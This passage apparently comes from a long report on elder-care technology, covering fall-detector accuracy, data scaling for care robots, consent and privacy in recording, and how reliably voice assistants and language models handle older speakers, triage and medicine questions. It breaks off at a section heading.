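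This is promising, but nine falls staged by the developers are weak evidence. Even with no false alarms in 76 hours, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.2 a day. The camera's position also mattered, because after the researchers moved it behind the bed, all 17 falls that they staged over two days ended out of its view. A general model may need less training data, but it needs as much testing as any other detector.

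### A camera in a care home

*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on real falls among the people it was meant for. The study followed seven residents of a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. A depth camera on the ceiling of each room tracked 18 points on the resident's body and sent an alert when the movement looked like a fall. The system ran day and night for 22 to 63 days per resident. Two researchers then watched all the video without knowing what the system had detected.

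Of the 74 falls counted in 6,272 hours, the system detected 39 (52.7%) and staff recorded 21. Staff records are therefore incomplete, and a trial that judges a detector against them, as the nursing-home trial of the pendant did, may count real falls as false alarms.

The developers updated the system after the first four residents. Before the update it detected 16 of 40 falls, and afterwards 23 of 34. But false alarms also became more frequent, from roughly one every 200 hours to one every 107. Different residents took part in each phase, so the update may not explain either change. All the falls came from six people, so one resident who fell in an unusual way could have shifted the results considerably.

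### From 45% correct to 1 alarm in 75

The system's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were real falls, was 45.3%. This figure depends heavily on how often the residents fell. They had 74 falls in 6,272 hours, or about 103 per person per year. Nursing-home residents in general fall about 1.7 times a year (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025, *Robots in Nursing Homes*).

Suppose the same camera watched one of these more typical residents, with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms:

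1. Total alarms in the study: 39 ÷ 0.453 ≈ 86
2. False alarms in the study: 86 − 39 = 47
3. False alarms per resident per year: 47 ÷ 6,272 × 8,760 ≈ 66
4. Real falls caught per resident per year: 1.7 × 0.527 ≈ 0.9
5. Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 66) ≈ 1.3%, or about 1 in 75

The camera works as well as before, but there are far fewer falls to detect. For an older person at home who falls 0.3 times a year, only about 1 alarm in 400 would be real. This assumes the same false-alarm rate, which may be wrong because people with Parkinson's disease may make more sudden movements that look like falls.

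Staff may be able to manage the workload even if only one alarm in 75 is a real fall. In a home with 40 such residents, they would get about seven false alarms a day and catch a real fall every ten days or so. This might be worth doing if they can check an alarm on a screen in a few seconds. The wearable detector that Palmerini and colleagues tested would raise about seven false alarms a day for each person, or some 270 a day across the home. False alarms per person per day is therefore a more useful figure than the predictive value for comparing detectors.

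A person living alone who gets 66 false alarms a year, more than one a week, may well switch the detector off if each one brings a phone call or a visit. Junca and Junca's prototype first asks aloud whether the person is all right, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive. But the person has to hear the question and answer it sensibly, and someone with dementia may not be able to.

### Whether detection reduces injuries

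No trial has clearly shown that detection systems reduce injuries. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of such systems in hospitals and care homes. Nine measured the number of falls, and only one found a significant reduction, of 1.6 falls a month on average. Four measured falls that caused injury, and none found a significant change.

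In one Australian hospital study, the rate of such falls was 44% lower with the system, but the result was compatible with anything from an 83% reduction to a 79% increase. In a British trial with more than 1,800 patients, the rate was 60% higher, and the result was compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a threefold increase. These ranges are too wide to rule out either benefit or harm. Lee and colleagues also judged four of the five randomised trials to be at high risk of bias.

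The review may also have judged some detectors by outcomes they can't improve. Some of the systems were bed and chair sensors, which warn staff when a patient gets up and so could prevent a fall. A system that detects a fall after it has happened can't prevent the broken hip, but it can shorten the time on the floor, which the review did not include among its outcomes. A good detector can even look harmful in a trial that counts falls, because it records falls that staff would otherwise have missed.

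Malinsky and colleagues planned a three-month study in which a robot would patrol the rooms of 110 residents in dementia units during evenings and nights. They would count how often it found a fallen resident before staff did. The robot would visit most rooms once or twice an hour, so a resident could still lie on the floor for up to an hour. At 1.7 falls per resident a year, the group would have about 47 falls in three months, including some during the day, when the robot would not be patrolling. About one in ten residents who fall is seriously injured, so the study might include around five serious injuries, far too few to show whether the robot had reduced them.

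## Data for robots that handle objects and people

A fall detector only has to recognise an event, but a robot that brings a glass or guides an arm into a sleeve has to choose its next movement many times a second. Each choice changes what its cameras show next, so the robot learns from recordings of movement as well as from images. Developers now have hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings of people handling objects, but recordings of carers handling frail people are much harder to collect.

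### How a robot learns a household task

The most direct way to collect data is remote operation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, such as putting a cup on a tray, while a computer records the camera images and arm movements. In imitation learning, software then learns to predict the person's next movement from each image. Small errors can build up. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to one side, the camera shows a view that is not in the recordings, so the next prediction is worse and the gripper drifts further.

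Operating robots remotely is expensive and slow, and the recordings tend to cover few places and tasks, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Developers therefore increasingly record people without a robot. The Chinese company Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people using hand-held grippers. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year, according to Koetsier (2026), *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*.

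A robot can also learn by practising, through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards the movements that scored well. It fails often while learning, so much of the practice takes place in simulation, where a dropped cup does no damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes whole-body control software that the company trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Figure varied the simulated conditions widely so that the software would also cope with real ones.

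Many new systems start from a large pretrained model. Developers train it on a broad collection of recordings, then adapt it to a task with much less data. The model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table", and outputs movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained such a model, π0.5, on web data, recordings from other robots and about 400 hours of recordings from the type of mobile robot used for testing. In familiar surroundings the robot followed 86% of instructions. It followed 66% when the company left out the recordings that other robots had made in many different homes.

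### How success grows with data

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports early, careful measurements. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one task, the robot picked up a bottle, poured water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In another, it placed a computer mouse on its mat. Testers gave each step up to three points, and the researchers converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

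Every test used places or objects that were missing from the robot's training data. The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score of 1 shrank roughly as a power of the number of different places and objects in the data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 places, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place.

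To check this recipe, four people spent one afternoon recording two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The robot then folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%, across eight places it had never been in. Pouring water succeeded in 85% of trials but scored 0.92, because a robot that spills at the last step still earns points for the earlier ones. The success rate is more relevant to the care of a frail person.

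Companies have since extended these curves to far more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model that the company trained in 2025 on 270,000 hours of people handling things in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Its error also fell as a power of the amount of data. But this error measures how far the model's next movement differs from the recorded one, and the 2024 researchers found that this kind of error often failed to match real performance. More persuasively, success rose with the amount of pretraining data when Generalist ran blind comparisons on real robots. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, also required more than 550 hours of data on the tasks themselves. Generalist found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than the volume.

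*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) shows the curve flattening. Its developers pretrained models on increasing amounts of robot data, adapted each one with 50 demonstrations per task, and tested it in both familiar and altered conditions:

| Pretraining data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,005 robot hours | 87.2% | 59.9% |
| 8,475 robot hours | not stated | 71.0% |
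| 14,618 robot hours | 89.8% | 70.8% |
| 14,618 robot hours and 45,938 hours of human video | about 89% | 74.4% |

Beyond about 8,500 hours of robot data, adding more did not improve performance in altered conditions. The developers attribute this to the limited variety of scenes in remotely operated recordings. Adding human video then removed about an eighth of the remaining failures, but this took more than three times as many hours of video as of robot data. An older person's home will nearly always differ from the training conditions, so the right-hand column matters more.

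### Unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether its Helix 2.5 model could carry out tasks learned elsewhere in new rooms with new objects. Figure collected no data in the homes before the test. A humanoid robot running the model had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

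According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, another Chinese report, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Small error rates also add up over long tasks, such as the ten-step trip for a glass of water. If the tidying alone had succeeded 56% of the time, the robot would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The strict scoring and long tasks help explain why Figure's result is lower than the 2024 study's 90% on short table-top tasks.

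Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of human data, up to eight times the smallest, and found that their errors fell smoothly enough to forecast the largest model's result. As with Generalist's formula, these were errors in predicting movements, so they do not show how much data would raise 56% to 99%. The homes were also rented for the test, and no frail person lived in them. A frail person's home might contain a walking frame, an oxygen tube across the carpet and someone asleep in the bed.

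Other developers have reduced the data that a new task requires. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that combines skills from different tasks. According to The Decoder, an industrial two-armed robot using the model folded T-shirts with 80% success, though the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. That success rate matched that of experienced human operators steering the same robot through the task for the first time.

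Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, its average success rate across ten tasks was 59%, rising to 83% after brief further training on five minutes of data. IoT Tech News (2026) calls the success rates modest and the tasks short and simple. The results are impressive for so little data, but 83% is too low for a task such as handing someone a cup of hot tea.

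According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. It had risen from 17% to 25% over the year before that. The two highest-ranked systems are now general AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which control robots by writing code. But on the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best of these models finishes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

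### Long runs

Success rates are much higher on repetitive work at a fixed station. Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, averages 99% on tasks where GEN-0 averaged 64% and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1's pretraining used over half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore, and no robot data. Generalist then used about one hour of robot data for each new task.

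In its longest runs without intervention, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts, folded over 200 boxes and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 86 shirts in a row about 42% of the time. It would have about one chance in 70 million of packing 1,800 blocks in a row, so GEN-1's block-packing rate must be well above 99%. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it has tried fall short of 99%, and that others would need a higher rate to be useful.

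heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* describes three Figure humanoids sorting packages on a conveyor belt for 200 hours in May 2026. They handled nearly 250,000 packages without a hardware failure, according to HumanProgress. This is strong evidence that the motors and joints last, but it does not show how often the robots made sorting mistakes. Commercial deployments also rely on people. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's models at its customers' sites told Physical Intelligence that success had risen with each new version and that its "remote intervention team" was less tired. A home robot with the same reliability would need a similar team.

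### Why the last errors cost the most data

When a robot fails one time in ten, a few common causes like a transparent glass or a dim room probably account for most of the failures. Developers can record those situations and fix them. The remaining failures have rarer and more varied causes, such as a hearing aid at the bottom of the glass, a cat on the tray, or a blanket covering half the table. If one of these happens once in 1,000 trips and the robot needs 50 examples to learn to handle it, one robot making ten trips a day would take almost 14 years to collect them. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take five days, but only if their owners let the maker collect recordings from their homes. Fixing that cause would lower the failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

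A power law captures this pattern:

error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *N* is the amount of data, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly errors fall. Cutting errors to a tenth takes 10^(1/*b*) times as much data, which is 100 times if *b* is 0.5 and 10,000 times if *b* is 0.25.

Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time after training in 32 homes:

| Failure rate | Homes needed if *b* = 0.5 | Homes needed if *b* = 0.25 |
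|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 32 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 0.1% | 320,000 | 3.2 billion |

Both values are realistic. The 2024 researchers predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 different places and objects to reach a score of 0.99, which implies a *b* of about 0.5. In *Open-HumanWAM*, the fall in failures between 2,005 and 8,475 robot hours implies about 0.22, although that figure counts hours instead of homes. Reaching 99.9% reliability would take recordings from a large city if *b* is 0.5, but from more homes than exist if it is 0.25.

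Data alone is not a practical way to make a robot safe enough to lift people. By the earlier calculation from British risk limits, a robot could drop someone at most once in 1.1 million lifts. Even with *b* at 0.5, reducing a 10% failure rate to that level would take data from roughly 400 billion homes. The makers of a lifting robot would instead use locking brakes, a stable base and a strap that cannot slip, and let the learned software make only those choices where a mistake does little harm.

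The formula allows errors to keep falling forever, but a smeared camera or a weak motor causes failures that no amount of data will remove. The 2024 researchers considered adding a minimum error, but they had only six data points per curve and could not justify it. The formula also does not account for the size of the model. Generalist found that its smaller models stopped improving while larger ones continued to learn from the same data.

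Developers can do better than the formula predicts by choosing what to record. For example, they can stage rare events, such as a hearing aid left in a drinking glass, instead of waiting for them to happen. Better training methods can also reduce failures at every amount of data, and a robot that notices and corrects its mistakes fails less often with the same data. However, the formula counts all errors equally, so a robot could halve its failures by learning to fold towels neatly while still bruising people as often as before.

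### What is different about touching people

A dressing robot that learned from healthy volunteers may keep pulling an older person's stiff arm in a direction in which the shoulder does not move. The volunteers lift an arm, push a hand through the sleeve and wait. An older person with a stiff shoulder may be unable to lift the arm that far, and the sleeve hides the elbow from the robot's camera. An experienced carer puts the stiff arm in first and feels through the fabric when to stop.

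Pain is harder still to detect, because no sensor measures it directly. Most people will say when something hurts, but someone with advanced dementia may only grimace or go quiet. A person with a tremor may move their hand or mouth before a spoon arrives. A gripper that drags across thin skin can tear it with a force that would leave no mark on a younger person. A robot also has to interpret resistance. A person's arm may pull away because of a spasm or stiffness, or because the person does not want to be dressed, in which case the robot should stop.

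Recent robots succeed because they persist and improvise, which can be dangerous in personal care. When a fold goes wrong, Helix 2.5 steps back, changes its stance and tries again, even walking round to the other side of the bed. GEN-1 improvises actions that were not in its training data, such as shaking a bag to settle its contents. Generalist, which developed GEN-1, warns that improvisation can be a liability because a robot's actions have physical consequences. Trying again is useful when a robot is folding a towel, but could dislocate a person's shoulder when it is putting their arm into a sleeve. A care robot therefore needs many examples of when to give up, and few of these appear in recordings of successful chores.

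People's bodies also vary more than towels do. Stanford engineer Steve Collins told the university that "everyone is different, and they change over time". He thinks engineers would struggle to help most people even with weightless devices that had unlimited power. A robot that has learned how one man stands up may predict his movements wrongly after he has a stroke, or at the end of a tiring day.

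Better touch sensors would help. Monroe Kennedy's laboratory at Stanford has built soft silicone fingertips, each containing a camera that records how the surface deforms. They can detect sliding and twisting, pick up a basil seed and hold a blackberry without bruising it. Kennedy hopes they will one day help with bathing and dressing, but these results are for objects, not people.

### Experiments in physical care

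There is less research on robots that give physical care than on robots that talk. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots built on large pretrained models and finds physical assistance "comparatively underexplored". Its examples include a feeding robot that takes spoken instructions so it can follow people's preferences, and a system that coaches exercises to keep joints mobile. Guidance from a language model in the exercise system led people to touch with more appropriate force.

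In both systems, the language model mainly interprets requests or gives spoken guidance. Qiu and colleagues found no care robot of this kind that continuously monitors the person, assesses their state and generates new movements in response. Few of the studies systematically reported how their robots failed or how a carer should step in. Most measured engagement and participation, so they provide little evidence on whether anyone ate more, had less pain or needed fewer hours of help.

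The Stanford projects change the equipment instead of teaching a robot arm. Allison Okamura's laboratory has made inflatable tubes that can lift a person out of bed, and is designing clothes that assemble themselves from panels with motorised zips, for people whose shoulders are too stiff to put on a shirt. Her "magic sheet" grows underneath someone lying down, so that a single carer can move them. These designs avoid much of the data problem, because a soft sheet adapts to the body without any need for prediction. However, Stanford gives no number of participants or success rate for lifting or dressing, so it is hard to judge how close the designs are to use.

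After a stroke left him paralysed and unable to speak, Henry Evans used a research robot to shave, play games and scratch itches. His experience shows how much physical help can matter to someone who chooses it, but he was a determined early user and could decide every step himself.

Larger reviews cover other kinds of robot. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about safety and usability. She points out that these findings do not show that the humanoids now on sale can give personal care safely.

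### Consent, privacy and learning by mistake

Collecting enough recordings may be easier than it seems. If dressing needed as many examples as pouring water, 50 recordings of each of 32 people would be enough for a first version. A care home with 32 willing residents could supply these in 50 mornings, because its staff already dress them every day. People are harder to handle than bottles, so dressing surely needs more recordings, but a few care homes could supply even ten times as many.

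Obtaining the recordings fairly is harder, because they would show people half-dressed or in the bath. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend blurring images when detail is unnecessary, storing summaries instead of raw data and showing clearly when a sensor is active. These are good rules for a monitoring system, but blurring would remove details a dressing robot has to learn from, such as exactly how cloth catches on an elbow. A glove that records only the carer's movements and grip would reveal far less about the person, but a robot trained on that data alone would not learn what to look for.

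Consent is complicated because several people's interests are involved. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may want detailed data while residents prefer strict limits. A resident who depends on staff for washing may find it hard to refuse when those staff ask for consent. Someone with dementia may agree to be recorded in the morning and find the camera frightening by the afternoon, and a relative's signature does not settle whether recording should continue. Deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

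Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, as part of Figure's search for varied homes. A landlord can let a data collector into a home, but the medicines on the shelf are the tenant's. Permission from a landlord or a company that runs care homes should never replace the resident's.

Remote operation lets a stranger see inside the home even when nobody is deliberately collecting data. The company 1X sells a $20,000 humanoid called NEO, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks. Salvador advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses that data. These details may matter more than the price to someone who needs help in the bathroom.

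The hardest limit is that a robot can't practise freely on people, because its failures could injure them. π0.7 can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, and reinforcement learning depends on failures. Developers can let a robot drop 1,000 towels while it learns to fold, but they cannot let it drop a frail person. They can use mannequins or volunteers who pretend to be stiff, but simulated frailty has much the same weakness as simulated falls.

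A robot could collect examples of near-mistakes by moving slowly, under a strict force limit, with a carer ready to press a release button. Each time the carer presses it, the robot would record a situation that was about to go wrong. This would produce data on real bodies at much lower risk than recording actual mistakes, but it would be slow and would take up carers' time, which is already scarce.

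### Can simulation and pretraining close the gap?

The shortage of care data may well matter less than it seems. Pretraining on people's everyday movements raised Figure's success rate from 9% to 56%, even though most of that data was unrelated to the test tasks. GEN-1 reached 99% on some tasks with an hour of robot data each. If an hour were also enough for dressing, a handful of consenting people could provide it in about a dozen five-minute sessions. Simulation is improving too, and GEN-1.5 can copy a simulated demonstration on a real robot. Playground projects that the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year if progress continued at the pace since September.

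The main limitation of these results is the range of tasks they cover. GEN-1's 99% comes from handling boxes, phones and shirts, which, unlike people, do not react to being touched. Playground's projection extends a three-month trend, and at the slower pace of the past two years the figure would be about a quarter. NVIDIA taught its GR00T N1.5 model new actions from artificially generated examples instead of remote operation, but left full generalisation to new actions and places to future work.

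Simulating a person is much harder than simulating a box. A simulator can teach a robot to handle fragile skin only if someone has measured how that skin tears, and those measurements have to come from frail people. Simulation reduces how much of this data developers need, but they still need some to begin. Even for a robot's own balance, where the physics is well understood, the stopping monitor that Sun and colleagues trained missed many more dangerous moments when floor friction changed.

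Within a few years, pretraining seems likely to provide most of what robots need to learn to fetch and tidy, though they are still far from reliable in cluttered homes. It will probably reduce the data problem for robots that touch people, but not solve it. Equipment that a carer controls, such as Okamura's sheet, would be a sensible place to start collecting data. It could be useful immediately and, with the person's consent, record how real bodies move while the carer still decides when to stop.

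## How reliably voice assistants serve older people

A voice assistant can harm an older person by giving bad advice or failing to call for help. It turns speech into text, interprets the request, estimates how urgent it is, and then answers or acts. A mistake in an early step usually carries through to the end. If the 84-year-old woman says, "I have not taken my tablets," and the software misses the word "not", the assistant could cancel her reminder even if it does everything else correctly.

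### Hearing older voices

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The woman's sentence has six words, so losing either "not" or "my" gives an error rate of 17%, although losing "my" does no harm.

For speakers in general, the best speech recognition systems now have error rates of about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, compared with 20–30% in 2005, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech* (2026). In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) ran recordings of 83 older Americans reading Alexa commands through two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper. The error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for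 people with normal cognition. People with mild cognitive impairment did as well as those with normal cognition. A speaker's loudness, voice quality and pauses helped predict the errors.

Cohn and colleagues used fairly small versions of Whisper that can run on a laptop, and the larger of the two narrowed the gap, so bigger models would probably do better. But the test was easier than real life in some ways. The speakers read from a script, and the analysis excluded four people with severe impairment who had struggled to read it. It also excluded the command closest to a call for help of the 30 tested, which asked Alexa to phone a number, because it produced many errors for everyone.

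Speech recognition in other languages also appears less reliable for the oldest and most impaired speakers. In the German recordings of *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), all three recognisers made more errors with mildly impaired speakers than with healthy ones, and the most with speakers who had dementia. The German speakers did more varied tasks than reading commands, which may be why mild impairment made a difference there. In Chinese, *WildElder* (2025) reports fairly stable performance from age 70 to 85, a marked decline after 85 and the most errors between 90 and 95. The recogniser got about 10% of characters wrong for women and 17% for men.

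*WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper also fails in two ways when transcribing people with dementia. When a person speaks too quietly, it returns nothing. When it can't recognise the speech, it may invent text. Returning nothing is safer because the assistant can ask again, whereas invented text looks like a correct transcript. Many assistants also listen for a fixed time, so they may interrupt a slow speaker halfway through a request.

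### Recognising a call for help

Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, gave smart speakers to 100 older people in a South Korean county, most of whom lived alone. Saying "Help me" connected them to a control centre staffed day and night. In about seven months the speakers made three of these calls, all false alarms caused by misheard speech. That is roughly one false alarm per person every 20 years, compared with the 66 a year estimated earlier for a camera watching a typical care-home resident.

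The programme recorded no real emergency, so its sensitivity is unknown. Forty of the 100 participants had fallen in the year before. At that rate about 20 would have fallen during the programme, but nobody knows whether any of them tried to call for help from the floor. The researchers had also excluded 128 candidates for poor hearing and 59 for cognitive impairment, together a third of the 556 people they considered. The low false alarm rate was therefore measured among the people best able to use a speaker.

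The speaker also asked a question each day. By default, staff followed up after three days without a reply, and only on working days. This could reveal that a person was slowly getting worse, but it is far too slow for someone who has fallen and cannot get up.

A voice assistant that calls for help only when it hears a fixed phrase raises few false alarms, but it may miss a frightened person who says "I can't get up" or shouts a relative's name. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can recognise many such phrases. It could also mistake dialogue in a television drama for a call for help, so makers who widen the range of phrases need to measure false alarms again.

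### Judging urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. In one asthma case it mentioned a warning sign in the blood results but then reasoned that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

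The 52% miss rate comes from only four cases covering two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health had no misses in its 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13% of responses when a remark from family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3% without such a remark. This matters in elder care because relatives often speak for the patient and may have become used to the symptoms.

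Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six newer models. With the original prompt, 17% of the responses were not urgent enough. When the models could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%, but all of those answers recommended same-day care. The result therefore depends heavily on how testers ask the question and score the reply.

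60% of the free answers were also conditional, recommending more urgent care only if the patient checked or reported something further. This is reasonable advice for a fit adult, but a confused woman alone at night may be unable to judge whether her breathing has worsened. An assistant in her home should therefore ask her direct questions and call someone if her answers are unclear.

Newer models handle health questions better. In June 2026 OpenAI had doctors compare replies to such questions, and GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than older models and doctors who had unlimited time to write, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The share of ChatGPT health responses flagged for a factual problem had also fallen by 71% in two months. These conversations were typed, so the results don't include speech recognition errors.

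Self-neglect may be harder to judge than a physical emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of emergency care in 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). In those cases, they often recognised that the person could no longer protect themselves, but treated the case as less urgent because the person was not suicidal or violent. A frail man who has stopped eating could fit that description.

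### Advice about medicines

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 questions about taking another dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen, whose limits are printed on the packet. The right answer could be yes, no, or that the question lacked essential information. The models answered 45–62% correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 50%. They approved 14–60% of the doses that the label forbids.

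The researchers also tried adding a checklist, the facts from the label, or both. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-terra, responded as follows:

| Added to the question | Correct answers | Forbidden doses approved | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Label facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

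The checklist made the model more cautious, but the model then failed to approve many permitted doses. The label facts raised the share of correct answers without reducing dangerous approvals. Even at the lowest rate, 5.3%, the model approved about one forbidden dose in 19.

Frail people often take several medicines for several illnesses, which makes it harder to choose safe medicines for them. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a checker that applies rules drawn from clinical guidelines. ATLAS got the whole decision right in 92% of 201 cases, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model tested. The test's correct answers also came from guidelines, which probably gave ATLAS an advantage.

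In 76 other cases, the patient's first message left out important facts, and each system could ask up to three questions. ATLAS got 24% of the decisions completely right, and the best general model got 8%. A partly wrong plan is not always dangerous, and the automatic scoring found no unsafe recommendations from ATLAS in either test. But older people rarely give a voice assistant their full medical history, so the lower figures are more relevant to home use.

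Some advice is dangerous only because the person is old. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 500 risky requests from older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. An answer counted as safe only if it mentioned the age-related risk and did not encourage the risky act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers 89.8% of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 22.6%. This standard is strict, because an answer that suggests waiting for help without mentioning age counts as unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed both requirements in 3% of its answers, and GPT-4.1-mini in 28%.

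Most of the models could identify the danger when Fan and colleagues asked them directly, so they often failed to apply information they had. None of these tests on medicines and risky requests includes the newest models, which may do better.

### Conversations in homes and care settings

The early field results are now out of date. Older adults in Sweden talked with a robot that used GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Qiu and colleagues report that the robot often interrupted them, replied slowly, repeated itself or gave outdated information. The participants were Swedish speakers talking in English, which probably made these problems worse. The developers then improved the robot's turn-taking and held further conversations with 28 healthy adults aged 66 to 86, each lasting only about seven minutes, according to *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024).

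Later deployments have gone better. At a day-care unit for older patients, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over successive versions, and misunderstandings became less common after its developers added a language model. Residents of a retirement home did memory and language exercises with a robot over five weeks and generally received it well, but delays and speech errors continued. A comparison in dementia care found that a robot was more demanding than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet, because people had to remember the name that activated it.

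Ordinary voice assistants have a longer record in private homes. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) covers 9,328 interactions from ten-week trials with people who had mild cognitive impairment and their care partners. Each interaction was a command or a reminder that the user had set up. Such counts show that people used the assistant, but they don't distinguish reminders that worked from reminders that nobody acted on.

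### Calls that look for people in trouble

South Korea uses automated phone calls to check on older people who live alone. CLOVA CareCall, which runs on a language model from the company Naver, served about 30,000 people through 140 institutions by March 2025, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. The software talks with each person, analyses their answers and sends a report to staff.

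ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes a 2024 call from Naver's system to Chung Yun-hee, 77, who was vomiting and in severe pain. She managed only a few words before ending the conversation. The system alerted a social worker, and Chung had emergency surgery for a hernia. The case shows that such a call can work, but judging the service would also require knowing how many false alerts it raised and how many emergencies it missed.

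Better figures exist for a much narrower task. In 2020 an early system phoned people in Korea and Japan twice a day to ask whether they had a fever or breathing trouble. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of cases and missed one, according to *CareCall* (2020). Software can interpret yes-or-no answers quite reliably, but such answers reveal little about someone who is lonely or slowly declining.

A study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* examined transcripts from two Seoul services in 2024, one that followed a script and one that used a language model. People who gave longer replies mentioned pain, anxiety and resignation about three times as often as those who gave short replies, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the text. Both groups expressed polite thanks equally often. In *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid*, Yesil (2026) rightly concludes that officials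 should not treat a completed call as proof of safety. Yesil's other conclusion, that short replies hide distress, goes further than the evidence, because people in distress may talk more and some people who say little are fine. A service could ask a few fixed questions about urgent symptoms and then let the person talk freely.

### Why a fluent wrong answer is hard to notice

A wrong answer from a voice assistant is harder to notice than a stopped motor in a robot, because the assistant gives a wrong dose in the same calm voice as a right one. The log would show only a question and a prompt reply. The harm may also go unnoticed at first, since an overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver a day or more before the person feels seriously ill.

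Asking the assistant how sure it is does not help much in spotting errors. In the painkiller test, the models' stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Repeating the question is not a reliable check either. When the researchers did this, GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 94% of the time, although only 55% of its final answers were correct. The user is best placed to notice a mistake, but may be unable to if she asked because she could not remember the answer.

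### Limits that make advice safer

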